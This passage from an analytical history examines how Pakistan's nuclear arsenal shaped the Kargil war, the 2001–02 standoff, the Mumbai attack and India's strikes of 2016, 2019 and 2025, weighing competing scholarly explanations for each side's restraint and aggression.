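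The plans of 1989 and 1996 came before the nuclear tests, so the tests did not give the army the idea. The plans are still consistent with the nuclear explanation, because Pakistan already had an undeclared capability and, according to Bhutto, the generals were relying on it. The rejection of the plans is better evidence against a purely nuclear explanation. Pakistan had much the same capability in 1996 and did not attack, because its prime minister thought the diplomacy would fail.

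The nuclear tests may partly explain what changed between 1996 and 1999. Shireen Mazari, a Pakistani strategic analyst, argued that testing openly made deterrence more robust and so encouraged limited war. The change of leaders may also have mattered. Tellis and colleagues suggest that with different people in charge, the operation might not have happened or might have taken a very different form.

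Siachen mattered greatly to the Pakistanis involved. Musharraf called the glacier "barren wasteland" but insisted that it belonged to Pakistan, and Jilani said that without Siachen there would have been no Kargil. Tellis and colleagues list several other probable motives, including revenge for the defeat of 1971, anger at Indian shelling of a road in Pakistani-held Kashmir, and a wish to revive the flagging insurgency. These motives explain why Pakistan wanted to attack, but its leaders thought they could get away with it because they had nuclear weapons. Jilani gave both explanations and saw no conflict between them.

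The planners' mistakes about other governments raise a more serious doubt. Pakistanis interviewed for the RAND study thought the planners had expected little reaction from a weak Indian government. If India did fight, they expected foreign powers to intervene within days or weeks. Many Pakistanis also assumed the world would regard Kargil as a fair answer to Siachen. The United States had shown some sympathy for Pakistan after India's nuclear tests, and the planners may have expected that to last. They also believed the peaks would be extremely hard for India to retake.

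If the planners really expected no serious response, they had little need of a nuclear shield and might have gone ahead without one. But some of their optimism rested on the arsenal, because they expected the nuclear danger to make other governments intervene. One retired general also told Tellis and colleagues that Pakistan had understood the risks and gambled because every other option looked worse. A government making that gamble would have had good reason to value protection against the worst outcome.

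Pakistan's nuclear arsenal probably made an old plan look safe enough to try. There is much weaker evidence that nuclear weapons gave Pakistan its reason to attack, or that having them was enough to cause the attack.

### Why India stayed behind the Line of Control

India responded with infantry, heavy artillery and aircraft, but confined the fighting to a small area and kept all of these forces on its own side of the Line of Control. Kapur notes that crossing the line would have made the job easier. Staying behind it probably led to more Indian deaths, because soldiers had to climb towards positions they might otherwise have attacked from behind or cut off. By contrast, India had invaded Pakistan in 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons.

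Ganguly thinks Pakistan's arsenal was the main reason for India's restraint in 1999, because India feared that a wider war would turn nuclear. He acknowledges that no Indian leader has indisputably said so, and he argues by ruling out the alternatives. He thinks foreign opinion could not have held India back, because the public felt betrayed, an election was approaching and the governing party had few qualms about using force. He does not think American diplomacy explains the restraint either, since the fighting continued well after Washington tried to stop it.

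Kapur asked the decision-makers the same question. V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, told him that India stayed behind the line mainly because its political leaders wanted international support. G. Parthasarathy, India's high commissioner in Pakistan, said that India needed the world to accept that Pakistan was at fault.

The Indians also told Kapur they would have crossed if they had needed to. Malik said the government was prepared to reconsider the restriction at the army's request, but by early June the army was confident of winning without crossing. Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser, said the army never pressed for permission. George Fernandes, the defence minister, recalled that once the counteroffensive was under way, the government believed India was in control. Vajpayee told Kapur that nothing had been ruled out, and that he had never expected Pakistan to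 use nuclear weapons even if Indian troops crossed. Malik pointed out that Pakistan had just sent its own troops across the line without starting a nuclear war, so India thought it could do the same.

The two scholars agree that Pakistan's nuclear weapons led India to rule out a full-scale conventional war, as Malik told Kapur. But Kapur denies that the weapons were the main reason India did not make a smaller move across the Line of Control.

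Ganguly's argument depends on having considered every plausible alternative, but he doesn't address the possibility that India may not have needed to cross the line. An angry electorate wanted the intruders out, and the government could satisfy it by winning on its own side. Ganguly also dismisses foreign opinion too quickly, because staying on that side brought diplomatic rewards. Washington publicly rejected Pakistan's claims that India had struck across the line, and Tellis and colleagues found that Indian officials concluded from the war that appearing restrained is useful in general.

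Kapur has better evidence, but most of it comes from interviews conducted five to eight years later with leaders who had reputations to protect. He replies that leaders who wanted to look good could have claimed they had never considered crossing the Line of Control. He also argues that, since they admitted nuclear weapons had ruled out a full-scale war, they would probably have admitted it if the weapons had also kept them from crossing.

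The second point is less convincing than the first. Indian policymakers told Tellis and colleagues that they did not want to publicise Pakistan's nuclear threats, because that would make the threats more valuable. India loses little by admitting that it would not launch an all-out war against a nuclear power, but admitting that nuclear weapons had stopped it from advancing a few kilometres into Pakistani-held Kashmir could encourage Pakistan to try again.

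India's actions during the war give some support to what its leaders said afterwards. Tellis and colleagues describe extensive Indian preparations to widen the fighting in case Pakistan attacked elsewhere or the attempt to clear the peaks failed. These preparations fit Malik's claim that India would have crossed if it had been losing, but they do not prove it, because a government can prepare for an attack and then decide against it.

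The timing weakens the explanation that India had no need to cross. The restriction was in force when the air strikes began in late May, while India was losing men in frontal assaults and could not yet be confident of victory. Hope of foreign support, fear of escalation, or perhaps both must explain its restraint in those first days. Ahmad's warning on 31 May came too late to have caused the restriction, although Indian leaders already knew about Pakistan's arsenal.

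Pakistan's nuclear arsenal very probably ruled out an Indian invasion of Pakistan, which India had done before and was strong enough to consider again. It is uncertain whether the arsenal also kept India from crossing the Line of Control. On balance, the evidence favours Kapur's view that other considerations mattered more, at least once the Indian army was winning.

Kargil therefore fits neither version of the stability–instability paradox neatly. India's refusal to fight a full-scale war fits the escalation-risk version. But Indian leaders told Kapur that crossing the line would probably not have led to nuclear war, which is closer to the confidence Snyder described. They may have been too confident. Kapur warns that if India had crossed and advanced quickly, Pakistan might have feared for its survival, especially if the advance endangered the systems controlling its nuclear weapons.

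### Why Pakistan lost the heights

Pakistan's operation failed because India could recover the ground without threatening Pakistan's survival, which the nuclear arsenal deterred it from doing. India could bring up brigades, guns and aircraft because the battle took place in Indian-held territory. It accepted heavy losses because losing the ground would have endangered its supply route to Ladakh and Siachen and invited more seizures along the Line of Control.

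Many Pakistanis later accused Sharif of giving away in Washington what the army had won. They believed the troops could have held the peaks until the winter snow allowed an honourable retreat. Some also argued that India showed restraint only because it was too weak to widen the war. Tellis and colleagues reject both claims. India had won repeated victories in the second half of the campaign, often against great odds, and had prepared for a larger war.

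On 4 July, however, Pakistani troops still held positions and were still fighting, and India would have lost more men clearing them. The agreement in Washington spared India many of those losses and gave Sharif a way out of a battle Pakistan was losing. Riedel recalled, in the Dawn report, that Sharif "wanted desperately" to find a solution that would let Pakistan withdraw "with some cover".

The seizure could succeed only if outside governments stopped the fighting while Pakistani troops still held the peaks, and then pressed India to negotiate. The war between two nuclear states did attract attention, as the planners had expected, but the governments that became involved wanted Pakistan to leave. On 21 June the G-8, a group of leading powers, criticised the "infiltration of armed intruders" and called for the restoration of the Line of Control. Members of the UN Security Council assured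 India that they would not try to intervene in Kashmir. American officials suggested that Pakistan might face sanctions if it refused to pull back.

China's response particularly shocked Pakistan, whose newspapers had described China as the country's last reliable friend. When Pakistan's foreign minister went to Beijing, a senior Chinese leader reportedly advised Pakistan to stay cool-headed and exercise self-control.

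The Line of Control made it easier for foreign governments to respond. India and Pakistan had both accepted it in 1972, so governments that took no position on who should own Kashmir could still tell Pakistan to go back to that line. Allowing Pakistan to keep the peaks would have meant accepting a new line drawn by force.

Pakistan's cover story made matters worse. Aziz Siddiqui, a Dawn columnist, pointed out at the time that a government might plausibly deny responsibility for guerrilla raids, but not for men holding fixed positions across an enemy's supply lines. Some retired Pakistani officers and politicians thought honesty would have served the country better. Pakistan could then have presented Kargil from the start as a reply to India's seizure of Siachen, an argument it made only late in the crisis.

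The story probably weakened the nuclear shield as well, because Pakistan could hardly threaten nuclear war over positions it said its soldiers did not hold. Ahmad's warning concerned Pakistan's territorial integrity, and an Indian assault on a peak on India's side of the line did not clearly threaten that.

Pakistanis drew mixed lessons from the defeat. In interviews in late 2000, Tellis and colleagues found broad agreement that an operation like Kargil was not viable in the international climate of the time, although some still saw it as a victory thrown away. Most interviewees also believed that supporting the insurgency in Kashmir remained Pakistan's best way to pressure India, and some suggested that the violence could spread to other parts of the country.

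## The 2001–02 standoff and the 2008 Mumbai attack

After withdrawing from Kargil, Pakistan stopped trying to seize ground with its own soldiers, but militants based in Pakistan continued to attack India. Their attacks on India's parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008 both raised fears of war. India mobilised its army in response to the first attack but not the second, and did not attack Pakistan after either.

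### The parliament attack and Operation Parakram

On 1 October 2001 militants drove a vehicle full of explosives into the gate of the Jammu and Kashmir state assembly, killing 26 people. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. According to Ganguly, Pakistan condemned the attack but refused India's request to ban the group.

On 13 December gunmen in a car disguised as an official vehicle entered the grounds of parliament in New Delhi while it was in session. A guard shut the doors of the central hall, and the gunmen fought security forces outside for half an hour. Twelve people died, including all the attackers, but no politician was hurt. India blamed Jaish-e-Mohammed and Lashkar-e-Taiba, another Pakistan-based group, citing intercepted telephone calls.

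India responded with Operation Parakram, which sent about 500,000 troops to the international border and the Line of Control. Pakistan mobilised too, and roughly a million soldiers faced each other for much of the next ten months. India demanded that Pakistan shut down the militant groups and their training camps, stop fighters from crossing into Indian-held Kashmir, and hand over twenty fugitives. It also recalled its high commissioner from Islamabad, a step neither country had taken since the 1971 war.

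In the 2001–02 standoff, India practiced compellence, with its army as the threat, and Indian officials disagree about how close it came to attacking. For *To the Brink*, Stolar (2008) interviewed several of them, including two former members of the cabinet's security committee. Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser, said the committee had decided unanimously to cross the border and was about to launch a "full scale war". Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, said there had been no risk of one. Vikram Sood, who ran India's foreign intelligence service, said his agency thought a short war with limited aims was possible, but he did not know whether anyone on the committee was considering a larger one.

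An army officer in Punjab told Stolar that his troops had orders to attack on 11 January. Kapur describes a more limited plan for that month, to strike training camps and seize territory in Pakistani-held Kashmir. The government's records are still secret, and Stolar treats his conclusions as tentative.

The United States particularly wanted to prevent a war because it was fighting in Afghanistan with Pakistan's help, and Pakistan was moving troops from the Afghan border to face India. American officials advised Pervez Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, on what to say in a televised speech. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, asked India's ambassador to wait for the speech.

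In the speech on 12 January 2002, Musharraf promised to stop any organisation from using Kashmir as a cover for terrorism. He also outlawed Jaish-e-Mohammed and Lashkar-e-Taiba, but refused to abandon the Kashmiri cause. Mishra said the speech led the committee to postpone the attack. Sood suspected that Musharraf's promises did not cover militants in Pakistani-held Kashmir, but recalled a feeling that India should give Musharraf another chance.

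### The second peak

On 14 May 2002, three militants dressed as Indian soldiers attacked an army camp at Kaluchak, near Jammu. They killed 30 to 33 people, depending on the count, many of them soldiers' wives and children. India told Pakistan to withdraw its high commissioner, and Prime Minister Vajpayee told troops in Kashmir that the time had come for a "decisive battle".

The army's plan was now more ambitious than the one Kapur describes for January. Three strike corps, the large formations India keeps for invasion, would advance from Rajasthan into the Thar Desert to destroy Pakistani forces and seize territory. On 25 May Pakistan tested a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to most of India's large cities.

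In another speech on 27 May, Musharraf promised that Pakistan would never allow the export of terrorism. Mishra told Stolar that this ended the crisis, but the next day Singh publicly called the speech "disappointing and dangerous". Pakistani officials, fearing air raids, cut the power at night in parts of Pakistani-held Kashmir. Mishra, interviewed four years later, could not understand why they had done so. The United States urged its citizens to leave India. Senior American officials had believed that war could come by design or by accident, according to a study described in Rediff's *When India, Pak nearly went to war* (2006).

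Armitage flew to Islamabad on 6 June and obtained Musharraf's promise to permanently end infiltration across the Line of Control. He then took the promise to New Delhi and announced it to reporters. Mishra recalled that in private Armitage sounded less confident that Pakistan would or could keep it. Within days India began recalling its warships and reopened its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. The armies began to demobilise only after state elections in Jammu and Kashmir that autumn, according to Krepon in *Terrorism in India*.

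### What India's threats obtained

India got public promises, a ban on two militant groups, some arrests and, for a time, less infiltration. The general commanding Indian troops in the Kashmir valley reported a "perceptible dip" after Musharraf's May speech. Indian leaders told Kapur that the operation had worked. George Fernandes, the defence minister, said the army had stayed mobilised to show that another attack would bring an immediate response, and that there had been no more attacks. But the Kaluchak attack came during the mobilisation, and India did not attack Pakistan in response.

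Pakistan never handed over the twenty fugitives. Infiltration fell after the January speech, but Ganguly notes that snow makes the mountains harder to cross every winter, so India's threats may not have been the cause. Violence in Kashmir declined in later years, but the Indian government still counted 1,667 terrorist incidents there in 2006 and estimated that infiltration was only 4% lower than the year before.

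Kapur doubts that the mobilisation caused much of the longer-term improvement. He attributes the improvement mainly to American pressure on Pakistan after the September 11 attacks, and to militants' attempts to kill Musharraf, which gave the Pakistani government its own reason to act against them. Mishra gave the mobilisation more credit, telling Stolar that the 2003 peace process could begin only because the two countries had come so close to war.

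India's central demand, that Pakistan stop infiltration, was hard to enforce. It required continuous effort, which Pakistan could relax once Indian troops had gone home, whereas handing over a fugitive was a single act that India could check. The Belfer Center's *Revisiting India's Restraint in Response to Mumbai* concludes that Musharraf did not keep his pledge. Lashkar-e-Taiba continued to operate under another name.

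### Nuclear fear and other restraints in 2002

Ganguly considers three explanations for India's decision not to attack: that it lacked the means for quick strikes, that American diplomacy restrained it, and that it feared nuclear war. He accepts that India was short of mobile forces with night-vision equipment, which would have made raids on training camps difficult. But India had enough troops in position for a larger war, and its government had defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons. He concludes that the fear of nuclear war was decisive.

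Kapur thinks nuclear weapons had little effect in January, when India held back mainly because its threats seemed to be working and it had lost the advantage of surprise. He thinks they mattered more in May and June. V. K. Sood, a former vice chief of the Indian army, told him that India could have cut off the Pakistani provinces of Punjab and Sindh, but that Pakistan would then have used nuclear weapons. India therefore planned to damage Pakistan's army without inflicting a catastrophic defeat. Kapur also includes the risk of nuclear escalation among several reasons India eventually stood down.

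India's slow mobilisation would have been a serious problem even if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons. The Indian army took more than three weeks to get ready, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and Washington time to intervene. General Padmanabhan, India's army chief, said his objectives became less achievable with each month. By June the Indian commander in the Kashmir valley expected heavy losses for small gains.

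Indian officials have generally denied that they feared nuclear war. Singh wrote in his memoirs that "a nuclear dimension just did not exist", and Mishra told Stolar that sane voices in Pakistan would prevent a nuclear war. But an analysis reported by UPI (2004) found that India played down the nuclear danger during both peaks of the crisis to avoid supporting Pakistan's description of Kashmir as a "nuclear flashpoint".

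India's war planning is more revealing than these denials, but the evidence is mixed. Vikram Sood's agency assumed that a war would have to be short and limited, and Stolar thinks Sood probably would not have expected only a limited war if Pakistan had no bomb. But army officers told Stolar that they could have destroyed Pakistan's missiles and air force, and that its main road and rail links were likely targets. Such attacks could have crossed the thresholds for nuclear use that a Pakistani general described to Italian researchers, who published them soon after the January peak.

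Pakistan's arsenal probably limited the size of the war that some Indian leaders would consider, and gave them a reason to accept promises they did not fully trust. But it did not rule out an Indian attack. If Mishra's account is right, India was days away from war in January and decided to wait because of a speech.

### The attack on Mumbai

On 26 November 2008 ten gunmen landed by boat in Mumbai, India's financial capital. They attacked two luxury hotels, the main railway station, a Jewish centre and other targets over about 60 hours. Estimates of the number killed range from 166 to 172. Handlers in Karachi directed the gunmen using live television coverage, according to the Belfer Center. India's commandos arrived about ten hours after the shooting began. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Attacks in Mumbai, India, and Implications for U.S. Interests* (2008) cites a senior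 police official who said the gunmen made no demands.

The death toll does not explain why this attack caused a crisis between India and Pakistan. Bombs on Mumbai's commuter trains had killed 209 people in July 2006, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), yet the Stimson Center's *Anatomy of a Crisis* notes that accounts of the major crises usually leave that attack out. The 2008 siege, by contrast, unfolded on live television for three days, and police captured one of the gunmen, a Pakistani named Ajmal Kasab.

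The evidence against Lashkar-e-Taiba is strong. According to Shivshankar Menon, India's foreign secretary in 2008, Pakistan's own Federal Investigation Agency acknowledged in a May 2009 report that the "defunct" group had launched the attack from inside Pakistan. Menon also accuses Pakistani army officers of training the gunmen in *Insider account why India didn't attack Pakistan after 26/11*.

The main evidence of state involvement comes from David Headley, an American of Pakistani origin who made seven trips to Mumbai to scout for the attackers. He said he was working for both Lashkar-e-Taiba and the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service. He testified to an Indian court that the ISI had helped plan his scouting, choose the targets, and train and equip the gunmen. Headley had inside knowledge of the plot, but he had made a plea deal in the United States to avoid the death penalty,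 which gave him an interest in providing testimony that prosecutors would find useful. If he was truthful, some ISI officers took part, but his testimony does not establish that Pakistan's top leaders ordered the attack.

Pakistan denied that the state was involved. It called Lashkar-e-Taiba "defunct", which let it admit where the attack came from while keeping its distance from the attackers. According to Menon, Pakistan's information minister lost her job under army pressure after she admitted that Kasab was Pakistani. The authorities put the group's leader, Hafiz Saeed, under house arrest but released him in June 2009. They also detained its military commander, Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, and a court granted him bail in 2015. Pakistani courts later jailed both men for financing terrorism, not for planning the Mumbai attack.

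### India's decision not to strike

At the time, Menon urged the government to retaliate with an open strike on Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters at Muridke in Pakistani Punjab or on its camps in Pakistani-held Kashmir, along with covert action against the ISI. He hoped this would deter further attacks, protect India's credibility and satisfy an angry public. The national security adviser organised a review of military options, and the heads of the armed forces gave their views to the prime minister, Manmohan Singh.

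Menon later decided that Singh had been right to hold back. The camps consisted of tin sheds and huts that the group could quickly rebuild. Its buildings at Muridke stood near schools and hospitals, so bombing them would almost certainly have killed civilians. American missile strikes on al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan in 1998 had achieved little. A larger war would have hurt the Indian economy during a global financial crisis.

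Menon also feared that an Indian attack would help Pakistan's army by rallying the public behind the generals and weakening a new civilian government that wanted better relations with India. It would also have made the massacre look to foreigners like another quarrel between India and Pakistan, with both sides sharing the blame.

Nuclear weapons have a smaller place in this account, where Menon mentions them mostly in connection with foreign governments. During the attack, he says, the Pakistani army asked the United States and Britain to restrain India from starting a war between two nuclear states. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* similarly describes Pakistan's nuclear signals in such crises as more a form of diplomacy than Cold War brinkmanship. Kapur's escalation-risk version would predict this behaviour.

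Menon also says that an Indian strike would probably have led to war, and Indian leaders were discussing how such a war might escalate. *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon 2012) concludes that American diplomacy succeeded largely because those leaders did not want to risk an open-ended war that could get out of control. The Belfer Center article argues that India first decided against using force and then asked Washington to press Pakistan. If so, American pressure was not the main cause of India's restraint.

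Fear of nuclear war probably did more to rule out a large war than to rule out a raid. Menon's objections to bombing the camps would apply even if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons, because a raid would have achieved little. Without those weapons, however, India could have considered a much larger attack, as it did in 1965. Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir that year, and India sent its army across the ceasefire line to destroy their assembly points. Ganguly quotes the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, who compared this with 1990, when India fought infiltrators only on its own side. The comparison supports the view that nuclear weapons restrained India but does not prove it, because Pakistan's regular army also attacked in 1965.

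Restraint brought India some diplomatic gains. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on senior members of Lashkar-e-Taiba, and Saudi Arabia deported a suspect to India. The Wire's *What India Did After 26/11 and How It Served the Country* credits that restraint with some years of relative freedom from terrorism. But India did not get Pakistan to punish the planners of the Mumbai attack.

### Cold Start and the Nasr missile

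Since Kargil, India had been looking for a way to punish Pakistan with conventional forces while keeping the fighting below the level at which Pakistan might use nuclear weapons. The slow mobilisation of 2001–02 made the search more urgent, and in 2004 the Indian army presented a set of ideas known as Cold Start.

Under Cold Start, smaller forces based near the border would attack within days, before Pakistan was ready or foreign governments could intervene. They would advance along several routes, damage Pakistani units and perhaps hold some territory to bargain with, but they would go only a short distance to avoid threatening Pakistan's survival. India would in effect be using Pakistan's method, making a limited attack and relying on its own nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear reply.

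Pakistan is narrow, and much of what it needs to protect lies close to India. Stolar points out that the roads and railways joining its main cities run for most of their length within 100 miles of the border. An advance that Indian generals considered shallow could therefore look to Pakistani generals like the start of an invasion. Kapur warned in 2008 that India's new thinking could make a future conflict escalate quickly.

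Indian critics predicted that Pakistan would respond by changing its nuclear posture. According to the Belfer Center article, India's foreign policy community decided the risk was too high, and strategic restraint became the preferred policy. India did not use Cold Start after Mumbai, but its army remained interested in faster offensives, and Pakistan treated the threat as real.

In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, meant for use against Indian forces on or near the battlefield. Pakistan said it could carry a nuclear warhead. Pakistan came to describe its policy as "full spectrum deterrence", meaning it would have nuclear weapons suited to every level of conflict, from an attack on a city to a limited conventional advance. Cold Start depended on India being able to respond to militant attacks with conventional force without starting a nuclear war,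 and Pakistan intended the Nasr to take away that option.

The Nasr has a similar purpose to NATO's short-range nuclear weapons in Cold War Europe, and the same weakness. In its nuclear doctrine, published in 2003, India promises massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian forces anywhere, so if Pakistan fired a small weapon at a column of tanks, it could lose its cities. India's threat also has a credibility problem, because destroying Pakistani cities in return for some tanks would invite a nuclear attack on Indian cities.

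The Nasr may still deter India by making escalation harder to control, because Pakistani commanders near the fighting might fire it rather than lose it. This danger strengthens the nuclear shield in Kapur's account, but it also makes an unintended nuclear war more likely. The Nasr appeared after the Mumbai attack, so it cannot explain India's restraint in 2008.

### Why proxies suit a nuclear shield

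Pakistan's use of militants avoided the problem that defeated it at Kargil, where India could retake the peaks without invading Pakistan. After the attacks on parliament and Mumbai, the gunmen were dead or captured, and India had no territory to retake. To use force, India would have had to strike inside Pakistan or Pakistani-held Kashmir, where the risk of a wider war was greater.

In the salami-tactics model, a terrorist attack leaves the victim almost nothing to recover (V), because retaliation cannot bring back the dead. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile only if the future losses it prevents (F) exceed its cost (C). Menon argued, in effect, that F was small, because Lashkar-e-Taiba could soon rebuild the tin sheds and attack again. Pakistan's arsenal raised C by making a larger war more dangerous.

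Deniability also helps the sponsor because the victim needs time to gather evidence and persuade other governments that a state was responsible. Meanwhile, public anger may cool and diplomats can intervene. The sponsor can also present its nuclear threat as purely defensive, since it claims to have attacked nobody. Pakistan could not sustain that claim at Kargil because its troops were holding fixed positions. The claim is easier to sustain when the attackers are ten gunmen in a hotel, even if India does not believe it.

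Proxies can also draw their sponsor into a crisis it does not want. The attack on parliament came when Pakistan was under American pressure and had troops committed near Afghanistan. Kapur argues that Pakistan had supported the groups responsible for this attack and the one at Kaluchak as part of a strategy that nuclear weapons made safer, but he does not claim that it ordered either attack. Ganguly doubts that Pakistan could control every group it had helped, and thinks it is hard to show that its nuclear arsenal caused the increase in attacks.

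The militants did not win Pakistan any territory or move the Line of Control. India kept hundreds of thousands of security personnel in Kashmir, which was expensive, but it did not give up its claim to the region or accept outside mediation over it. A militant group may be able to kill people and frighten investors but not to hold a district or make a government sign a treaty.

Repeated attacks also gave India more reason to retaliate. Once its leaders expected further attacks, they had more to gain from preventing them, and restraint became harder to defend to voters. Menon wrote in 2016 that no Indian government was likely to respond to another attack like Mumbai as Singh had. India used force against targets on Pakistan's side of the Line of Control after militant attacks in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

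## India's strikes on Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025

India answered three later attacks in Kashmir with force, and each time it struck deeper into Pakistan. In 2016 its soldiers raided positions just across the Line of Control. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a hillside in Pakistan proper. In 2025 it fired missiles at two cities in Punjab and then at several air bases, including one beside the capital. Pakistan had nuclear weapons throughout, so their existence alone cannot explain why India held back after Mumbai but struck after these three attacks.

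### Uri and Balakot

On 18 September 2016 gunmen attacked an Indian army camp at Uri, near the Line of Control, and killed 19 soldiers. Eleven days later the army announced that its special forces had crossed the line overnight and attacked "launch pads", where militants wait to slip into Indian-held Kashmir. It said it planned no more raids. The two armies had raided each other's posts for years, but usually in secret.

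Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had warned in a television interview that month that Pakistan did not keep its battlefield nuclear weapons as showpieces. After the raids, Pakistan said that they had never happened and that Indian troops had only fired across the Line of Control, killing two Pakistani soldiers. Because the government denied the raids, it did not have to retaliate, and the crisis faded. India had openly sent troops across the line, which it had avoided doing at Kargil, but the raids were so small that they barely tested Pakistan's nuclear threats.

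On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber drove into a convoy near Pulwama, in Indian-held Kashmir, and killed 40 paramilitary police. Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. On 26 February Indian jets bombed what India called the group's training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory, which India had not bombed since the 1971 war. India said it had killed many militants. Pakistan said the bombs had landed among trees, and independent analysts who studied satellite images found the main buildings intact.

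The next day, Pakistani aircraft retaliated by dropping bombs near Indian army positions across the Line of Control. Pakistan said it missed on purpose. In the air battle that followed, Pakistani aircraft shot down an Indian MiG-21, and Pakistani troops captured its pilot. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denied. Indian air defences destroyed one of India's own helicopters by mistake.

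The nuclear signals were clearer than in 2016. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the military's spokesman told reporters he hoped they knew what that meant. Officials later said that India had threatened to fire missiles and Pakistan had promised to fire more in return. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike. No public evidence confirms this. Khan released the pilot on 1 March, and the fighting stopped.

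Both governments could take encouragement from this. India had bombed Pakistan proper without provoking a nuclear reply, while Pakistan had hit back at once and India had gone no further. This encouragement may be part of the reason that, as a Pakistani analyst observed in Dawn in July 2026, each crisis from 2016 to 2025 was bigger than the last.

### The attack at Pahalgam

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow near Pahalgam, a tourist area of Indian-held Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, which India considers a cover name for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim.

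India held Pakistan responsible for the Pahalgam attack. Pakistan denied any involvement and proposed a neutral investigation, according to UA.News' *Pakistan extends ban on Indian aircraft until November 24* (2026). The political scientist Christopher Clary notes in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) that India released little information tying Pakistan to the group. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway, because Pakistan had a long record of supporting militants. That record makes Pakistani help plausible, but it does not show that Pakistan's leaders approved this attack, or that nuclear weapons made them bolder. Pahalgam is therefore much weaker evidence than Kargil that a nuclear arsenal encourages aggression.

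India began with non-military pressure. On 23 April it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the region's rivers and on which much of Pakistan's farming depends. Pakistan replied the next day that it would regard any attempt to divert the water as an act of war. Pakistan has also said that economic strangulation is one of four circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, though suspending the treaty falls far short of cutting off the water.

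### The strikes of 7 May

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, in what it called Operation Sindoor, India struck five sites in Pakistani-held Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab. Seven of the sites were close to Indian-held Kashmir, and the Indian army appears to have hit these with guided artillery and drones.

The remaining two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were cities in Punjab with decades-old links to Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India hit them with cruise missiles, which it had never used against Pakistan. Muridke was the site Menon had wanted to bomb in 2008. Observers had widely assumed that both cities were too sensitive for India to strike. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes Punjab as the heartland of Pakistan's army and the centre of its economy and politics.

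India attacked no Pakistani military targets that night, and its spokesman called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan said it had lost 40 civilians, including 15 children. Clary doubts the Indian figure, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been emptying buildings that India might hit. He thinks India mainly wanted to show that no part of Pakistan was a safe haven.

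Within hours, Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. It claimed to have downed six, with five over Indian-held Kashmir and one over Indian Punjab. A *Washington Post* investigation that Clary cites found three crash sites and identified two of the wrecks as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, types Pakistan does not fly. Clary finds evidence for up to four losses, and the National Bureau of Asian Research counts four. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, admitted at the end of May that India had lost aircraft. He rejected the figure of six but gave no number himself.

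India's restraint may have contributed to these losses. Attacking Pakistan's air defences first would have made its pilots safer, but it would also have killed Pakistani soldiers and undermined India's claim to be striking only terrorists. This restraint is some of the best evidence from 2025 that Indian leaders limited their force out of concern about escalation, because it probably put their forces at a disadvantage, but it does not show how much of that concern was about nuclear war.

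Clary suggests the crisis could have ended there. India had punished the groups it blamed, and Pakistan had inflicted losses on the attacking Indian forces. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that those losses were not enough to deter the next Indian attack.

### Drones that Pakistan denied sending

On the night of 7 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones against western and northern India, and it sent more the following night. The Indian government named fifteen targets of the first attack. Many of the drones seem to have been cheap ones meant to clutter radars and find air defence sites, and they did little damage.

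India responded on the morning of 8 May with drones that home in on radars, and said it had knocked out a radar in Lahore. It described its response as "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's attack.

Few Pakistanis could see India's later attacks as replies to Pakistani drones, because their military denied until the last night of fighting that it had sent any. To them, India had bombed the country on 7 May and then attacked its two largest cities, Lahore and Karachi, without provocation. The military's spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Pakistan's denial in 2016 that it had been hit helped to end that crisis, but its denial in 2025 that it had hit India made India's replies look like new attacks and added to the pressure to retaliate.

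India's strikes on radars also gave Pakistani commanders reason to suspect that India was preparing a larger air attack, since each radar lost left Pakistan more exposed to one. India could still present the radars as modest targets because destroying one killed few people.

The two armies fired on each other across the Line of Control with artillery, mortars and small arms. More than 50 people died there, many of them villagers. They may account for most of the deaths in the conflict, which Clary puts below 200 in total. India later named six service personnel killed, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026). Neither army tried to seize and hold the other's posts. Clary found no reports of ground forces exchanging fire south of Kashmir.

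### Air bases and nuclear sites

On 8 May the American vice president, J. D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". By the next morning in Washington, his government had received what officials described to CNN as alarming intelligence. Around noon (9.30 p.m. in India), Vance phoned Modi to warn him of a high probability of dramatic escalation.

The public does not know what the intelligence was. The call came before the heaviest fighting, so that fighting cannot have prompted it. Clary considers preparations to launch conventional missiles, but doubts that these alone would have alarmed officials used to seeing such missiles in Ukraine and the Middle East. He also suggests that American agencies may have seen changes in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Such changes have drawn Washington into earlier crises. This is informed speculation, but if it is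 right, Pakistan secretly sent its strongest nuclear signal of the crisis to the United States.

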